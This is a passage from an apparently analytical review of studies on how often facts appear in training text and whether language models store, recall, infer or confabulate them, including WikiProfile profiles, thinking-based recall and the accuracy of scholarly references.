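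The study tests the formula by using it to edit the state for one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The formula's quality score is the share of edits that work.

Across 24 relations, the quality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores were above 0.9 on average once subjects and objects had appeared together about 4,400 times for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, and between 1,000 and 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter version and GPT-J. The paper's abstract and table differ on which of the last two needed more. Relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had a good formula by then. The study didn't retrain models with different counts, so it can't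 show that exposure caused the formulas to form.

Formulas estimated from examples the model got wrong worked about as well as those from examples it got right, so a good formula is weak evidence that the model recalled any particular fact. A linear formula could also rely on cues in a name. If the model's internal state for a Korean-looking name contains information about the name's origin, a formula for citizenship could produce "South Korea" for someone the model has never read about.

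Accuracy was much higher than the quality of the formula for only two relations: which constellation a star is in, and which company makes a product. Both involve rare pairs. OLMo-7B got 84% of the constellation questions right after seeing a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked, and the stars and constellations appeared together just 21 times on average.

Both relations may be easy to guess from the name. Many product names contain the manufacturer's name, and some star names, such as Alpha Centauri, nearly give the constellation, though others in the test, such as Arcturus, don't. High accuracy without a good formula might therefore be a sign of name cues, but two relations are too few to tell. An easy check would be to remove the names that contain the answer and measure accuracy again.

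### Estimating frequency from the model

The study also tests whether measurements of the language model can predict how often a name appeared in the training text. The predictions came from a statistical model trained on the quality of the formulas, the language model's accuracy, and the probability it gave to the right answer. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

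| What is predicted | Tested on | With the formulas | Without the formulas | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Frequency of the object | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence count | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence count | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

In each case, the statistical model was trained on data from one language model and tested on the other, without using the second model's counts in training.

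The formulas helped most in predicting object frequency in GPT-J. On OLMo, they were hardly more accurate than guessing the average when predicting the co-occurrence count, which is better evidence of whether a model could have learned a fact. The scores for co-occurrence are high mainly because most of the true counts are close to the average.

Single predictions can be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method estimated 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry.

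## What can popularity show when the training data are not public?

OpenAI and Google don't publish the text that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on, so nobody outside the companies can count how often it mentions Dante with Florence. Estimating a name's frequency from a model's internal states is imprecise and requires the model's parameters, which the companies also keep secret. Researchers therefore need a substitute for counts from the training text.

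Wikipedia page views are the easiest popularity measure to get, but they assign the same number to every fact about a subject. Counts of how often two names appear together in a public corpus are specific to that pair. The same pairs tend to be common across public corpora, but none of these corpora can show that a pair was missing from a private one. For scholarly papers, researchers can use the number of works on a topic or the number of times a paper has been cited. Citations are fairly specific because a reference list usually gives a paper's authors, title, year and journal together.

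A low figure on any of these measures is weak evidence that a model never learned a fact. Google researchers have tried a more direct test, which checks whether the model can finish the sentence that states the fact.

### Stored facts and accessible facts

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases in 13 models. One of their examples is the question of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail to name the band when given the club.

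Their test, WikiProfile, consists of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid answers that are easy to guess. For example, the instructions rule out "South Africa" as the missing words in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___", because the country is easy to guess from the city.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. In a second version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. The model gives eight responses to each version and passes if more than half of the gradable ones are correct. The researchers call a fact encoded if the model passes either version.

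They then ask four questions without the article. Two ask for the answer in the usual direction, such as "At which event did the film 'There's Still Tomorrow' premiere?" The other two are reversed, such as "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" The model knows the fact only if it passes all four. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct responses to question $q$, $E$ the two encoding tests and $Q$ the four questions, the definitions are:

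$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for some } q\in E \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in Q$$

Calderon and colleagues say that a model recalls a fact if it has encoded the fact and also knows it. This is a narrow use of "recall", since a model that finishes the Wikipedia sentence from memory also answers because it learned the fact.

They asked the four questions both with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that the model writes before it answers. They always tested encoding without it, to make it harder for a model to work out an answer it hadn't stored. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

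| Profile | Meaning | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 61.6% | 43.5% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 21.5% | 20.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 12.2% | 19.0% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
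| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 4.0% | 14.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family encodes far more facts than the smallest, but it also has more recall failures because there are more encoded facts it can fail to recall.

The 0.8% for GPT-5 in the category "inference without encoding" does not measure how often the model guesses. Calderon and colleagues describe the category as covering educated guesses, answers derived from other facts, and facts that their encoding tests missed. But a guess that works without the article will usually work with it too, and the fact then counts as encoded. If the guess also works on all four questions, the fact counts as direct recall.

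The reversed questions make this less likely. A model might guess a singer's nationality from her name, but it can hardly do the reverse. However, a reversed question often needs extra details to have only one answer, and those details can also help the model answer. A model that had learned only that Cortellesi directed *There's Still Tomorrow* could answer the question about the Rome festival without having learned where the film premiered.

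### Facts from popular and unpopular pages

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views with those from the fifth with the most. The results for GPT-5 were:

| | Least popular fifth | Most popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 90.7% | 98.4% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 52.9% | 77.8% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly or with thinking | 79.3% | 93.8% |

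The product of the first two rows is the share of facts that GPT-5 both encoded and directly recalled, which is about 48% for unpopular pages and 77% for popular ones. Most of this 29-point difference comes from recall. If GPT-5 had encoded the unpopular facts as often as the popular ones but still recalled 52.9% of those it encoded, the difference would shrink by about four points.

A wrong answer about a rare entity doesn't necessarily mean the model never learned the fact. *Beyond Reasoning* also found that further training can help a model recall facts it has learned, but only if it already produces the right answer occasionally.

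GPT-5's accuracy on very obscure people is not a reliable estimate of how often it guesses correctly. If it learned nine-tenths of the facts on the least popular pages, many of its right answers about these people could be recall. Invented people are a safer control because the model has no facts about them to recall. Saynova and colleagues' threshold of 1,000 page views was reasonable for GPT-2 XL, but a similar threshold would probably put many facts that GPT-5 learned on the wrong side.

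The unpopular facts also weren't necessarily rare in the training text. They all come from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer probably used, and other websites copy its articles, so a page with few readers may still have appeared in the training text several times. The result is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only on one obscure web page. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect proxy and expect a more direct measure to show stronger trends.

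### A strict test and a lenient one

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the other tests. Even if all six tests were equally hard, more facts would count as encoded than as known.

GPT-5 did worse when questions were reversed. Among the facts it encoded, it passed both ordinary questions for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, it would pass all four for about 61%. The profile shares imply that it passed all four for about 65%, so success in one direction only weakly predicted success in the other.

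Requiring a model to pass in both directions also widens the gap between popular and unpopular facts. Suppose a model passes the questions in each direction for 88% of popular facts and 73% of unpopular ones, and the results in the two directions are independent. It will then pass both for 77% and 53%, almost exactly GPT-5's figures. The gap is 15 points in either direction alone but 24 points for both together. Encoding has the opposite rule, which tends to narrow the gap.

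The scoring doesn't account for everything. GPT-5 still failed at least one of the ordinary questions for 17% of the facts it encoded, even though those questions ask for the same answer as the unfinished sentence. That figure better indicates how much the article's text helps than the 35% gap between encoding and full knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues also found that GPT-5 does better on reversed questions when it is given four options. It then passed 91% of them, compared with 86% of the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the model has learned the connection in both directions but has trouble producing it in one. This seems plausible, although multiple choice also rewards partial knowledge. For example, someone who recognises only one of the four films as Cortellesi's can pick it without knowing anything about festivals.

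### Could the model guess from the article?

More seriously, a model might finish the sentence correctly without having learned the fact, because a hundred words about a person give many more clues than a name does.

The instructions to Gemini set two requirements that can conflict. The answer has to be hard to guess, but the text before it has to point to a single answer. An item can satisfy the instructions and still be easy, as one of their own examples shows. It says that sixteen of the country singer Mark Collie's singles have charted on ___, and the answer is "Hot Country Songs". A model that knows the name of the American country chart could easily fill this in without having learned anything about Collie. Another example asks where the basketball coach Adrian Griffin grew up, and the answer, Wichita, is much harder to guess. The researchers kept the documents behind these examples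 out of the final test, so we can't tell from them how many of the 2,150 facts are guessable.

The smaller models provide a partial check. Gemma 3 1B was given the same texts as GPT-5 and encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so being able to read English isn't enough to encode most of them. But a model this small is also bad at guessing, so its result doesn't show how well a good guesser could do.

Gemma 3 27B is a better comparison. It encoded 88.1% of the facts from popular pages and 65.4% of those from unpopular ones. If it were mostly guessing from the text, popularity shouldn't matter this much, unless the articles on popular subjects contain more clues. It also did not encode over a third of the unpopular facts, so the text doesn't make those answers obvious to a fairly capable model, though GPT-5 can presumably guess some of them.

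Encoding stays high in the leading models even when scoring requires nearly every response to be correct. This does little to rule out guessing, because a model can make the same correct guess eight times in a row.

We can at least ask how much guessing it would take to change the conclusion. Suppose a model that had learned none of the unpopular facts could complete half of them from the article. The correction for guessing then gives

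$$r=\frac{0.907-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.81$$

so GPT-5 would still have learned about 81% of them. The guess rate would have to be about 82% before this estimate fell to 48%, the share that GPT-5 recalled directly. However, if the facts it learned are also the easier ones to guess, a guess rate of 50% guarantees only that GPT-5 learned at least 41%.

The guess rate is therefore worth measuring. Researchers could test a model on facts about events that happened after its training text was collected. The model would get an ordinary Wikipedia article, but it couldn't have learned the answer. WikiProfile seems to contain some facts suitable for certain models, such as which museum received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. Researchers could also replace the person in an article with an invented one. They would then have to change any album titles, dates or teams that reveal who the original was.

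A later, smaller-scale study of the same problem, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random or wrong first token lowered accuracy.

Sok and colleagues point out that such a correction doesn't by itself show that the model had encoded the fact, because the cue gives away part of the answer. Given "Buda", for example, a model could easily guess "Budapest" without having learned the fact. They therefore compared the right beginning with a wrong one that suggested the same type of answer and that the model considered about equally likely. Models continued the right beginning more confidently, even when it wasn't among their own top candidates. This is better evidence that the models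 had learned something about the answer.

WikiProfile could use a similar comparison. If a model is much more confident in "Wichita" after the text about Griffin than after an equally detailed text about another American coach, it has probably learned something about Griffin. Otherwise, the text may just make "Wichita" a plausible answer.

### What does thinking recover?

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Of the facts they hadn't encoded, it recovered only 5% to 20% according to the paper's text, or 5% to 15% according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account by Calderon and Yona (2026) for Google's research blog. The profile shares imply about 19% for GPT-5-mini, which fits the wider range better.

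The shares imply that GPT-5, with thinking, got 64% of the facts it had encoded right and 17% of those it had not. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only about 100 facts.

Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has already stored. They also found that thinking made these models give the right answer more consistently over the eight attempts, which trying a wider range of answers would not have done.

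But inference could produce some of the same difference. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that never learned where Oasis first played. It might remember that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played, and infer the answer from that. A model that can do this while thinking could probably also do it when the article supplies the background, so the fact would count as encoded. The facts that count as not encoded are the ones the model got wrong even when given the article, so we'd expect them to be hard to infer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference would partly explain the pattern, but they prefer the simpler explanation because each question asks for a single fact and shouldn't need much reasoning.

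Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps with such questions. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. But a model that invents facts while thinking is more likely to give an invented answer.

Thinking before answering lets a model show more of what it learned, particularly about unpopular subjects. But the related facts that help it retrieve an answer can also help it infer one, so a right answer after thinking is weaker evidence that the model had learned that particular fact.

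### Scholarly references and topic size

Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a full reference to a scholarly paper. In *Predictable Confabulations*, researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 that the models returned. The topics range from energy, with 8.6 million works in the public index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works.

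A verification service compared the authors, title, year, journal and identifier of each reference with public records. The researchers multiplied this score by one for relevance to the topic, so an irrelevant reference earns nothing even if it exists. They fitted the results for 16 models of known size to this curve:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\,(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

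$P$ is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is flat at both ends. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of about 0.58 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on rural school dropout. In the formula, having ten times as many works on a topic raises quality about as much as doubling the model's size.

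The fit excludes the largest closed models because their sizes are unknown. But in 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher on topics with more works. Grok 3 showed almost no relationship between the two.

The number of works on a topic is a rough measure of exposure because it doesn't show how often the training text mentions any particular paper. It also affects how hard the task is. A model asked for ten references on energy can choose the ten it recalls best from millions, while one asked about rural school dropout has only 32 to choose from. The quality of the references could therefore rise with the size of the topic even if the typical energy paper were no better represented in the training text than the typical paper on school dropout. According to the study itself, its measure combines the number of facts about a topic with how often the text repeats them.

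Citation counts avoid some of this. Among the references that the models got right, those from larger models had fewer citations. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. We'd expect this if a small model learns only papers that appear very often and a large one also learns some that appear less often. But the medians cover only correct references, so we can't use them to work out the chance that a model recalls a paper with, say, 800 citations.

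### When guesses almost never succeed

At the bottom of the curve, models produce references that look right but mostly don't exist. The service could verify 22 of the 215 references Llama 3.2 1B gave. The 236 references from Qwen3 8B had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

These are relation priors, which don't help in this task. Smith is a sensible guess for an author's surname, just as London is for a birthplace. A model that always answers London will sometimes be right, but one that combines Smith with a plausible title, journal and year will almost never describe a real paper. Average quality was 0.054 for Qwen3 8B and 0.078 for Llama 3.2 1B, and even these low scores include some real references.

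A guess rate near zero makes the recalled share $r$ nearly equal to the accuracy $A$ in the formula for guessing, so the rise in quality is easier to interpret than the rise in accuracy on birthplaces or citizenships. A model that gives the full details of a real paper has almost certainly learned them, even if nobody can search its training text. At the floor, these models kept producing references when they had almost nothing to recall, so a fluent, confident answer is not evidence of recall.

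Guessing can still raise the score, because the score gives credit for individual details, and a made-up reference may happen to share a year or a journal with a real one. The researchers also tried a stricter measure, which checks only whether the title belongs to a real paper, and the curve fitted equally well. But a bland invented title about renewable energy is quite likely to match one of half a million works on the subject, whereas one about biometric voter registration has only 171 to match. The rate of correct guesses on this measure may therefore rise with the size of the topic. Requiring the title, authors and year to match together would mostly remove the problem.

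The verification seems reliable. In 301 ratings by human reviewers, the service never accepted a fabricated reference, although it missed 17 real ones. One of the researchers co-founded the service, and the other four carried out this check without him.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a smaller topic. The second score is far too high to come from guessing. But a real paper that is only partly relevant gets half credit, so the model may have recalled well-known work on school dropout in general and little or nothing about rural areas.

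One reference can also mix recall with guessing. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The model had evidently learned that Dahl wrote the book, but the changing years suggest it guessed the date.
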